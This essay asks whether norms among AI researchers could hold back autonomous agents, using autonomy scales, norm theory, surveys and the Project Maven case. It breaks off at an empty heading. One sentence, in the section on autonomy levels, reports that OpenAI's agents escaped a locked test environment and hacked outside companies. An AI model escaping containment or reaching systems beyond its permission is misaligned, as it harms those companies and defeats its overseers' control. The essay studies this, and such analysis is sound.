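# Whether norms among AI researchers and engineers can hold back autonomous agent development

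## The claim and what it would take for it to be true

Professional self-restraint in AI is the idea that the researchers and engineers who build AI systems could prevent or delay the development of some of them. They might refuse assignments, sign public statements, require a licence to enter the occupation, or decline to publish certain results. Most recorded refusals in AI have concerned military uses. Whether the same means could hold back autonomous agents is a separate question. An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human approval of individual steps.

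In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) of AI Impacts describes one version of the hope that researchers can hold back dangerous AI. Her examples of slowing it include halting whole categories of work, which could happen if AI researchers agreed that certain systems posed catastrophic risks and should wait until they no longer did. She also suggests helping researchers to organise and stop their own work if they think it could kill everyone. Grace does not claim to know that this would succeed, but she objects that people worried about AI had dismissed such options without much thought.

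### Levels of autonomy

Companies use the word "agent" for anything from a single prompt and reply to customer-support software that works through a long chain of steps. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a five-level scale based on how much of a program's course the AI model decides and how much the developer fixed in advance.

| Level | What the model decides | Who is in control |
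|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course; the program just outputs its text | Human |
| Router | Which of several preset paths the program takes | Human decides how functions work, system decides when they run |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Human decides what functions do, system decides how they run |
| Multi-step agent | Whether to continue, and what the next step is | Human decides which functions exist, system decides which to use, when and how |
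| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | System |

Software that answers customers' emails can give a model different amounts of control. As a router, the model only decides whether a message takes the billing or the technical path. With tool calls, it picks the refund function and fills in the amount. A multi-step agent looks up the order, writes to the warehouse and decides by itself whether the job is finished, but it has only the functions that a developer gave it. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs a new function when it lacks one for the job.

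Mitchell and colleagues want developers to stop short of the last level, which they describe as systems that write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They base this on a review of product marketing, industry surveys, case studies and research papers, from which they identified fourteen values that agents might serve or damage. They then considered how more autonomy would affect each value. Some effects were mixed, since a more autonomous agent can assist more and save more time but can also replace workers or leave someone a complicated set of errors to fix. For privacy, safety, security and flexibility, they rated the risk as simply increasing with autonomy.

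Their clearest reason for drawing the line at the top level is security. On the four lower levels, developers control which code the agent can reach, so they can, for example, block contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code can open breaches that no developer foresaw. The paper also cites a case from 1980, when computer systems falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and it took people comparing one warning system with another to find the error. The paper concludes that full autonomy has no clear benefit and many foreseeable harms, and it favors semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

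The review covers what people have written about agents and does not count accidents at each level, so it cannot show how much risk the last step adds. "No clear benefit" also seems too strong, given the paper's own finding that assistance and efficiency grow with autonomy. The paper does discuss opponents, who argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) would be fully autonomous by nature, so giving up full autonomy means giving up its economic gains and its help against hunger and climate change. The paper's reply, that such a system should also stay under some human control if anyone builds it, mostly restates its position.

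The paper recommends mechanisms of human control, methods for verifying that agents stay within limits, and common labels for the levels. It does not recommend that researchers refuse work. It therefore identifies something a norm could forbid, but does not settle who would follow such a norm.

A norm also needs a line that people can recognise, and researchers draw this one in different places. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) agrees with the conclusion, but its three-level scale defines a fully autonomous system as one that can develop its own objectives, without responsible human oversight. An agent that writes an unforeseen script to finish an assigned task could be fully autonomous by Mitchell's definition and fall well short of Adewumi's. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, repeats the judgement that fully autonomous agents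 are not yet in operation. Yet on a plain reading of the last row of the table, any coding assistant that writes and runs a program already qualifies, so the classification depends heavily on how the phrase about predefined constraints is interpreted. Constraints can also fail. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One of the two was Hugging Face, where Mitchell and her co-authors worked when they wrote their paper.

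### Professional norms

A professional norm is a rule of conduct that members of an occupation follow because they expect their peers to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. The definition adapts the account of social norms that the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), worked out. Her opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, gives exact conditions. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a sufficiently large part of P consists of people who

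- know that R exists and applies to situations of type S; and
- prefer to conform to R in those situations, on condition that they believe (a) that enough of P conforms and (b) that enough of P expects them to conform, and may punish them if they don't.

Bicchieri allows that for some people the expectation alone is enough, without the possibility of punishment. She calls everyone who meets these conditions a conditional follower. People follow the norm only when enough conditional followers believe that (a) and (b) hold. A rule can therefore be a norm in a group where hardly anyone obeys it.

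Bicchieri has in mind situations where interests conflict but everybody could gain by cooperating. In her example of a prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the lone cooperator 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Someone who accepts a norm of cooperation ranks the outcomes differently, from best to worst: mutual cooperation, mutual defection, cheating a cooperator and cooperating alone. Her best choice then depends on what the other player does. Suppose, for illustration, that these four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 to her, and that the other player cooperates with probability q. Cooperating is then worth 1 + 3q on average and defecting 3 − q, so she does better by cooperating only if q is above one half. Other numbers would change the threshold, and Bicchieri expects thresholds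 to vary between people anyway. An engineer who would gladly refuse to build unsupervised agents if most of her colleagues also refused may well build them if she thinks most of her colleagues will.

This is why a widely shared private opinion is not yet a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) recounts interviews in which every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. AI researchers could likewise each privately oppose developing autonomous agents while expecting the rest to go ahead. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, offers an example of a private opinion in AI. He has written a long essay in favour of being able to restrain AI development, and states that he speaks only for himself. His essay may persuade colleagues, but his holding the view places no expectation on them.

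A company policy binds employees through their employer's authority, and the employer can rewrite it. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes frameworks such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework as voluntary. Open-source projects write policies too. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), a study of popular open-source projects, found that some accept AI-assisted contributions but bar fully autonomous agents from contributing. The study also records a project whose maintainers replaced their ban on AI-generated contributions with guidelines for coding agents.

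Laws carry formal penalties. The European Union's AI Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring, and a company that breaks the ban risks a fine whatever its engineers think of the rule. By contrast, the rule in machine learning against training a model on the data that will later test it works as a professional norm. A researcher who breaks this rule and hides it has usually broken no law, but she can expect her peers to think less of her and to distrust her results.

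A norm is harder to change on purpose than a law or a policy, which legislators or managers can amend. But people can evade a norm, and Bicchieri notes that they do so by avoiding situations where it applies or by disputing what kind of situation they are in. A company could do the latter by adding an approval button that staff press without reading what they are approving, and calling its agent supervised.

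### Restraint of a use, a property or a pace

Costly restraint means not building or releasing something although it would bring money, status or a competitive lead. We learn little from restraint that gives up none of these. Grace observes that the whole world coordinates on eating barely any sand, because almost nobody wants to. Similarly, an engineer gives up little by turning down a project that her company was about to cancel. For companies, Carlsmith separates "burning a lead", where a developer that is ahead spends its spare time on safety and does not fall behind, from "dropping out of the race", where it slows down even though others will overtake it. A company gives up far more by dropping out, so evidence that it would burn a lead is weak evidence that it would drop out.

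It also matters what people are trying to restrain. The Google employees who protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied AI to drone footage, objected to a particular use of AI. Mitchell and colleagues object to a property, autonomy, in any product that has it. The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" addresses the pace of development. In it, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

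Success with one of these does not guarantee success with another. An engineer can refuse all weapons work and still spend her career making office software more autonomous. A general slowdown would delay agents along with everything else, including systems that nobody objects to.

Researchers disagree about how far an agent's autonomy can be separated from its capability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer). They argue that developers can deliberately choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from how capable it is. If they are right, engineers could insist on an approval step and still ship a very capable product, and an employer would lose less by agreeing to their demands. But another scale, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 and *Defining AI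 Agents* summarises, ties higher levels of autonomy to progress towards artificial general intelligence. On that view, a norm against autonomy would be hard to keep without also restraining capability, and employers would lose much more by accepting it.

### The five premises

For professional norms to prevent the development of some class of autonomous agents, five things have to be true.

1. Shared norm: enough researchers and engineers accept a rule against building such agents.
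2. Costly compliance: they obey the rule when it costs them pay or position.
3. Leverage: their withdrawal hurts the employer enough to change its decision.
4. Coverage: the work does not simply move to others.
5. Durability: the restraint outlasts staff turnover and outside pressure.

Bicchieri distinguishes between a norm existing and people following it. This is roughly the difference between people sharing a norm and complying with it when that requires sacrifice. Leverage, coverage and durability are outside her theory, because they concern employers, rivals and successors who may never have accepted the norm.

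Larkfield, an invented company, has forty engineers who could build an agent that writes and runs code inside clients' networks without anyone's approval. Thirty of them think this is wrong, and each knows the others agree. They refuse to work on it and lose their bonuses. The other ten cannot finish the project, so Larkfield cancels it. The refusal continues even when new engineers join and a client gets angry, and no other firm has people both able and willing to take up the project, so nobody builds the agent.

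In this example, the agent still gets built if any one of the five premises fails, even when the other four hold. If only five engineers object, the other thirty-five build it. If thirty object but give in once their bonuses are at stake, the agent is built a little later and some of its builders feel bad about it. If the thirty hold out but the remaining ten can do the job with AI coding tools, Larkfield continues the project. If Larkfield does cancel, a competitor whose engineers never accepted the rule might sell the same agent the next spring. Even if no competitor appears, most of the thirty might leave within two years, and Larkfield could restart the project with replacements who see nothing wrong with it.

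Because the argument needs all five premises, it is less likely to hold than any one of them. If each premise had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the premises are surely not independent. For instance, a norm that covers most capable engineers leaves an employer with fewer replacements, so wide coverage increases their leverage.

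Coverage depends partly on what rival companies and countries want. "Pacing the Frontier" says that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. Axios called the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do. Carlsmith thinks this may be too gloomy. In his example of a race to superintelligence between two countries, the risk of human extinction is 50 per cent if your country gets there first, 60 per cent if the other does, and 10 per cent if neither rushes. If the other country races, you have reason to race as well. If it holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and you may well prefer to hold back too. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are then both stable, and much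 depends on what each side expects of the other, as with Bicchieri's conditional followers. Carlsmith adds that a rival who doesn't believe in the danger will race regardless. His example also concerns extinction, whereas a company deciding whether to sell a somewhat more autonomous office assistant may see no comparable risk to itself.

Delay requires less than prevention. Refusals only have to slow the project, which can happen even if management never changes its mind. The work can move elsewhere as long as moving it takes time, and the norm has to last only as long as the delay is useful. Grace criticises the habit of treating any pause that isn't permanent as no pause at all, and Carlsmith holds that even temporary restraint can make a significant difference because safety research takes time. However, a delay at one company doesn't slow its rivals. If refusals set Larkfield back by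 d months and its nearest rival is g months behind, the first such agent is delayed by the smaller of d and g. A twelve-month setback with a rival four months behind therefore delays it by only four months. The rival also releases first, which bears on an objection Grace reports, that slowing down may mostly hold back the more careful developers and let reckless ones get there before them.

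## What AI researchers agree on about autonomous agents

Many AI researchers worry about where their field is going, and some have publicly estimated the risk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects several of these estimates. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk at about 50 per cent without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 per cent within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

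Estimates like these are not a norm in Bicchieri's sense, because someone can believe that AI may well kill everyone and have no view on which projects a colleague should refuse. Surveys come closer to showing whether researchers share a rule about refusing projects, and the clearest results concern weapons.

### Weapons and other military work

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 3,030 researchers contacted in September and October 2019, 524 completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent saw two of three military applications and said whether they would support or oppose other researchers in their country working on them. Of those asked about lethal autonomous weapons, 58 per cent were strongly opposed, compared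 with 20 per cent for surveillance tools and 6 per cent for military logistics.

This question suits the study of norms fairly well, because it concerns what other researchers may do and not only the respondent's own plans. Zhang and colleagues then asked opponents of lethal autonomous weapons how they would react if their own organisation took up the work. Of these, 75 per cent said they would avoid the project, 42 per cent (31 per cent of all respondents) said they would resign or threaten to resign, and fewer than 1 per cent said they would do nothing. But respondents risked nothing by threatening resignation in a questionnaire. Academics were also more likely to respond than people in industry, and many academics may never face the choice.

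People in industry were less hostile to military work in general. For *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (2020), Aiken, Kagan and Page wrote to about 4,000 AI professionals at American companies in spring 2020 and got 160 responses (4 per cent). Of the respondents, 38 per cent felt positive about Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40 per cent were neutral and less than a quarter felt negative.

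Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each respondent read about one hypothetical Pentagon contract. Only 21 people read about predicting extreme weather for disaster relief in the United States, and 18 of them (86 per cent) were willing to work on it. Only 19 read about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in combat, and eight of them (42 per cent) were willing. Across all the contracts, resigning or threatening to resign was among the least popular responses.

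Willingness to work on the headset was half as high, even though a headset is not an autonomous agent. This suggests that respondents objected to battlefield use rather than to autonomy. Zhang and colleagues' results cannot show which of the two respondents objected to, because a lethal autonomous weapon involves both. A survey meant to find a norm about autonomy would have to ask about something like an agent that runs a company's payroll without anyone approving its steps.

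A larger survey by RAND, an American research organisation, had similar results. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), RAND questioned 1,178 software engineers between December 2020 and April 2021, and at least a third of those from three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses of AI. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares two surveys and reports that most tech professionals in both were willing to work on Pentagon projects, although their views varied with the end use. All of these people answered before ChatGPT was released, so their answers are a poor guide to what researchers now think about agents.

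### How fast AI should advance

More recent surveys cover the pace of AI as a whole. AI Impacts, Grace's research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 675 researchers chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity's future. The group asked a similar question in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the later figures.

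| Preferred rate of progress | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Much slower | 4.8% | 9% |
| Somewhat slower | 29.9% | about 25% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Somewhat or much faster | 38.4% | 34% |

In 2024, as many researchers wanted AI development to speed up as to slow down. The share who wanted a slowdown had barely changed, though they felt more strongly about it. Yet over the same period, researchers' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. Many seem to prefer another remedy, as 72 per cent wanted more research on AI safety.

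Respondents to the 2023 question had to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". This removes one of the main reasons not to slow down, the fear that a rival will get ahead. Even so, only about a third wanted slower progress, and presumably fewer would slow their own project while others carried on.

The 2024 sample has limits. AI Impacts invited people at 19,874 email addresses who had published in six leading venues in 2023, and it analysed 1,580 responses. Portfolio notes that researchers at frontier labs are probably underrepresented because their companies publish less and less in those venues. This gap is important because these researchers' refusal to build autonomous agents would matter most.

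There are newer polls, but they are small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran from 1 to 9 October 2026. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This may be the same poll, with the higher figure also counting those who wanted to stop. Even a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of nine or ten percentage points, so the Cybernews poll is weak evidence that opinion has changed since 2024.

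The Cybernews poll covered something close to autonomous agents: AI systems that help build better versions of themselves with little human involvement. About 30 per cent of respondents thought it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent thought it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI to have a good effect on humanity in the long run. These answers are predictions about what AI will do, so they don't show what work researchers think their colleagues should refuse.

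Researchers disagree even about the danger. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of human control before 2050. According to Omni's summary, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80 per cent, others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some thought that nobody knows enough to give a number.

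Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared the forecasts of Anthropic employees with those of American adults. By 2030, 91 per cent of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery, against 39 per cent of the public. More than half of staff also expected AI to be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then. It's hard to infer a norm from these forecasts, because an engineer who expects AI to be able to do most of her job within four years might conclude either that AI development should stop or that her company should build such AI before its competitors do.

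### What researchers expect of each other

Most of these results concern respondents' own views. Zhang and colleagues measured whether researchers disapprove of certain work by others, and a norm requires such disapproval. They did not measure whether researchers expect it from their peers. The AI Impacts question on pace concerns a private preference.

Aiken and colleagues came closest to measuring expectations. Their respondents largely agreed that their colleagues tend to share their views on the implications of their work. But relatively few chose negative reactions from peers as a personally compelling downside of Pentagon projects. They may have expected little disapproval, or they may have disliked admitting that it affects them. The same sample was split over Pentagon work, so either like-minded people end up on the same teams or some respondents overestimated how much their colleagues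 agreed with them.

Aiken and colleagues also asked who should be responsible for mitigating the negative consequences of new AI technologies. Nearly all of the 62 people who answered named national governments, and 91 per cent named companies. A majority named individual researchers, but ranked them as the least responsible. That is a problem for the idea of a professional norm, because engineers who see this mainly as the government's job have less reason to blame a colleague for what she builds.

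Researchers may share a stronger norm than they realise. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately hold a view but each believes that few others do, as when landlords are all willing to rent to unmarried couples but each thinks the others would refuse. This can sustain itself because people infer their colleagues' views from their behaviour. An engineer who dislikes an agent project but keeps quiet because she thinks she is alone appears to her colleagues to have no objection. If they keep quiet for the same reason, they all go on thinking they are alone.

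For example, suppose 70 of a company's 100 engineers would refuse to build unsupervised agents if at least 50 of their colleagues did the same. Each of the 70 guesses that only 30 colleagues feel this way, so nobody refuses. An anonymous poll reveals the true number. Each objector learns that there are 69 others, more than the 50 she requires, and all 70 can now refuse although nobody's opinion of agents has changed. But if there were only 40 objectors, each would learn of 39 others, and still nobody would refuse.

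Lethal autonomous weapons look more like the case with 70 objectors. Judging by Zhang and colleagues' percentages, about three quarters of respondents opposed work on them at least somewhat. The pace of AI looks more like the case with 40, since only about a third of researchers want it slower. Publishing that figure could discourage people who had assumed that most of the field agreed with them. This comparison is only a rough guide, because researchers who want slower progress may not be ready to refuse work.

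A survey could test for pluralistic ignorance about agents by asking researchers whether they would support a rule against building agents that take steps without human approval, and what share of their colleagues they think would. If the average guess fell well below the true share, telling people the result might help establish a norm. Without answers to both questions, we don't know whether researchers are hiding an objection to autonomous agents from each other or mostly don't have one.

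### Norms in favour of building

AI researchers largely agree that they should share their methods. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 84 per cent said that researchers must share a high-level description of their methods every time, although only 22 per cent said this about the trained model. Many also see limits to openness, since 59 per cent agreed that research institutions should seriously discuss the ethical implications of work before publishing it. But a researcher who kept a new method for building agents secret would break a rule that most of her peers seem to accept. If she published it, people who had never agreed to any restraint could use it.

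Researchers also like difficult and interesting work. Respondents to Aiken and colleagues' survey chose interesting problems more often than any other benefit of Pentagon projects, and one person's most convincing reason to take them on was "cool projects." This taste becomes something like a norm when colleagues admire whoever solves the hardest problem. Getting an agent to work for days without help is surely one of the harder problems, so people who followed a rule against it would give up status as well as enjoyment.

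Another obstacle is the belief that a careful lab should stay ahead, because if someone else would build dangerous systems anyway, it is better for responsible people to build them first. Aiken and colleagues found that more than three quarters of respondents trusted their own employer to develop AI in the public interest, but only a minority trusted American tech companies in general. This may help explain the belief's appeal. If most engineers think their own company is more responsible than its rivals, they can all favour restraint but want other companies to go first. This would also help explain how people can think AI has a substantial chance of causing extinction and keep working at a frontier lab, since anyone who accepts the argument would see refusing to build agents as helping a worse competitor.

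### Creating a norm by stigma

Some people who worry about AI propose creating a norm by stigmatizing certain work. In a mild version, AI researchers would frown on groups that massively scale up their models with little regard for safety. Supporters argue that influencing a culture takes fewer resources than doing research or lobbying governments, and that the culture of a small field can change faster than policy.

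Critics reply that companies build large models because customers want them, so researchers' disapproval will achieve little unless customers share it. They also expect rivals to continue the work of any lab that stops. Supporters answer that disapproval can slow a company without stopping it, because companies would have fewer people to build very large models if a tenth of researchers refused to work on them. One supporter suggested that if 20 per cent of researchers at major AI companies refused, that might be enough for a delay of about five years, but called this a wild guess.

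In a harsher version, unemployment, sexual uses of AI and violence committed with its help would provoke a public moral backlash, making AI research so shameful that researchers' friends and relatives would shun them. Researchers are used to high status and would be badly prepared for this. Many could find well-paid work in gaming or cybersecurity instead.

Critics of this prediction point out that the internet and video games gave people similar reasons for outrage and nobody banned them. AI also promises much larger profits, and at least one government may come to see it as essential to national security. Supporters reply that the benefits of very advanced AI are speculative, and that stigma has held back other promising fields, such as behaviour genetics. Some critics accept that a backlash is likely but expect it to target the wrong things, because anger about deepfakes or lost jobs could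 easily lead to rules that don't cover the most dangerous systems.

A public backlash could restrain researchers even if they shared no norm of their own. But it might also change who stays in the field. Supporters of the idea observe that fields under long-standing stigma end up consisting of people who can tolerate disapproval. If the same happened in AI, the people who cared most about others' opinions would leave, and a professional norm would have less influence on those who remained. The public also seems unlikely to distinguish between levels of autonomy, so an engineer who adds a human approval step to an agent could lose as many friends as one who removes it.

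## Project Maven and the reversal of Google's weapons pledge

In 2018 several thousand Google employees objected to Project Maven, a military contract, and about a dozen of them resigned over it.

### The protest at Google

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones collected more video than its analysts could watch. It wanted software that could detect as many as 38 categories of objects in the footage, including vehicles. Google signed up that September through an intermediary, ECS Federal, and kept quiet about it. Word spread among employees only the following year, when someone shared information about the project on an internal mailing list. *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones* (Conger and Cameron, 2018) made Google's involvement public about a week later.

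Google replied that it was supplying open-source software to recognise objects in unclassified images and flag them for human review, "for non-offensive uses only". The software is near the bottom of Mitchell and colleagues' scale of autonomy, because it only labelled objects and an analyst decided what to do next. The employees objected to what the military might do with the labels.

In April The New York Times reported that more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote, and they asked him to pull out of Maven and announce that Google would never build warfare technology. Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018) reported more than 4,000 signatures and at least a dozen resignations by June. Most reports give about a dozen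 resignations, though one later article gives "dozens."

The dozen employees who resigned were roughly 0.3 per cent of the signatories. Among the opponents of lethal autonomous weapons in Zhang and colleagues' survey, 42 per cent said they would resign or threaten to. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since Maven was not an autonomous weapon and nobody counted the Google employees who only threatened to leave. Others may have been waiting to see what management would do. Still, the gap suggests that surveys overstate how many people will quit.

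On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and would not seek another. The employees had asked Google to cancel the contract, but Google completed it.

A week later Pichai published Google's AI Principles, which listed four kinds of application that the company would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweighed the risks;
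- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly facilitate injury;
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms; and
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that it was unclear which weapons have injury as their "principal purpose". That wording might have permitted Maven itself, because a program that labels trucks in a video can be described as a tool for analysts. Pichai also left Google free to do other military work, such as cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare. None of the four exclusions concerned autonomy. The closest provision was a separate promise that Google's AI would be subject to "appropriate human direction and control", which left Google to decide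 what was appropriate.

In October 2018 Google withdrew from the competition for the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes a spokesperson who said that Google could not be sure the work would align with its AI Principles and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. Detrick (2018), in *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*, reports that Google had also wanted the Pentagon to divide the contract among several companies, and found it unclear why Google decided only four days before bids were due. If Google expected to lose, its principles gave it a respectable reason to withdraw.

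### What Google gave up

Greene had told employees that Maven was "only" a $9 million contract. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) gives higher internal figures. In September 2017 Aileen Black, of Google's defence sales team, wrote that Google would receive $15 million over 18 months and that spending was budgeted to reach $250 million a year as the programme grew. The Intercept took the $250 million to be Google's expected revenue, but Black's wording could also refer to the Pentagon's spending on the whole programme, which Google would have shared with other contractors.

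Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $137 billion in 2018. The table compares each contract with that figure, assuming that the $250 million was Google's alone and that Google would have won all of JEDI.

| Contract | Value per year | Share of Alphabet's 2018 revenue | Time Alphabet took to bring in as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven as signed | $10 million | 0.007% | About 40 minutes |
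| Maven as the sales team hoped | $250 million | 0.18% | 16 hours |
| JEDI | $1 billion | 0.7% | Under 3 days |

Besides these sums, Google gave up what it saw as a way into a market where Amazon and Microsoft were ahead. Black called Maven "directly related" to the Pentagon's move to the cloud. She also wrote that the Pentagon was speeding up Google's security certification, which she considered "priceless".

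But keeping the contract also carried risks for Google. In the same exchange, about six months before the protest, Fei-Fei Li, the chief scientist of Google Cloud, warned that the press would use the story to damage Google and said she would be "super careful" to protect the company's positive image. Management therefore had a commercial reason to drop Maven once it became public, apart from any fear of losing engineers. Outsiders cannot tell how much each consideration mattered, so the case is weaker evidence of engineers' leverage than it first appears.

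### Who took over the work

Google's departure did not stop Maven. In March 2019 The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, a Google senior vice president, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement, and Google had worked with the Pentagon on the handover.

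The military even kept Google's algorithms. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's history of the project, reports that another company maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and ended its Maven work. The company was apparently Xnor.ai, a Seattle start-up, since GeekWire describes Apple ending Xnor.ai's Maven work after acquiring it. Thousands of employee signatures had only moved support for the algorithms to another firm, and that support ended because the small supplier changed owners.

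Larger companies were also available. Amazon already had some Maven work when Google signed its contract, and both Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* and Kraus report that Microsoft and Amazon stepped in when Google left. Palantir, a data-analysis company that had no staff revolt comparable to Google's, gained the most. It began working with the Maven team in 2018 and built the platform that displays the results. One member of the team told Manson that Maven "brought Palantir back to life" when its Pentagon business seemed to be winding down. Palantir might have won this work even if Google had stayed, because Google had mainly supplied image recognition.

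*Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026) lists a $480 million Maven contract for Palantir in 2024, about $100 million more later that year, and a 2025 modification worth up to $795 million. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* states that the United States used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war in Iran.

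The system has also moved towards more autonomy. A person still approves each target, but one officer described accepting the algorithm's suggestions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Palantir's platform now includes a tool that gives users AI assistants with access to military information and software. The Google employees who objected in 2018 had no say in these changes.

Maven is therefore strong evidence against the coverage premise, at least for military AI in the United States. Google was one of several capable suppliers, and its nine months' notice apparently gave the Pentagon enough time to find a replacement.

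The protest may still have slowed the programme. Kraus calls it a major setback, and a member of the Maven team later blamed Google's resistance for a delay. He believed that better AI on drone cameras would have saved ten Afghan civilians killed in an American drone strike during the withdrawal from Kabul. He had an interest in the project's reputation, and neither he nor Kraus says how long the delay was. If he is right, the employees did slow Maven, but supporters of restraint would also have to account for those deaths. However, Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, the year of the protest, so any delay was probably modest.

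### The KAIST boycott and Dragonfly

In April 2018, while the Maven letter was circulating, about 50 researchers announced a boycott of the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST). One of its centres was collaborating with Hanwha Systems, a South Korean arms company, and the researchers feared that the two would develop lethal autonomous weapons. They promised to stop collaborating with any part of KAIST. KAIST soon clarified that it would not work on such weapons (Belfield, 2020, *Activism by the AI Community*).

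Fifty people got this result within weeks, whereas at Google it took thousands of signatures and about three months. A university depends on outside researchers for joint papers and reputation, so the boycott threatened something KAIST could not easily replace. The boycotters also risked less than the Google employees did, because KAIST did not pay their salaries. However, KAIST "clarified" its position, and if it had never planned to build autonomous weapons, the boycott stopped nothing. The promise also did not bind Hanwha, which could look for other partners.

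The KAIST boycott came closer to being about autonomy than the other 2018 campaigns discussed here. But neither the boycott nor Zhang and colleagues' survey shows whether researchers objected to the autonomy or to the killing.

In August 2018, two months after Google published its principles, it became public that the company was secretly developing Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Employees wrote another open letter. Data Center Dynamics judged that the project would probably violate several of the principles, including those on surveillance and human rights. The principles had not stopped the project, and employees again had to find out about it and organise against it. In an anonymous email circulating the letter, two employees called this "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole" and said that individual employees could not be the only safeguard against unethical decisions.

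A Google executive confirmed to a US Senate committee in July 2019 that the company had ended Dragonfly. But the problem the two employees had identified remained. Each campaign needs somebody to leak the project, colleagues willing to sign and enough public attention to embarrass the company, while management only has to approve the next project. Employees would find autonomous agents especially hard to oppose, because a company can add autonomy in many small product updates, and there may never be a single contract or launch to protest against.

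By July 2019, some Google workers thought the company was already getting around the pledge. The Intercept reported their concern that Google was avoiding controversial contracts itself while providing money and technology that helped bring AI to the Pentagon and the police. A company that does this can follow a rule about what it builds and still profit from military and police uses of AI.

### How Google reversed the pledge

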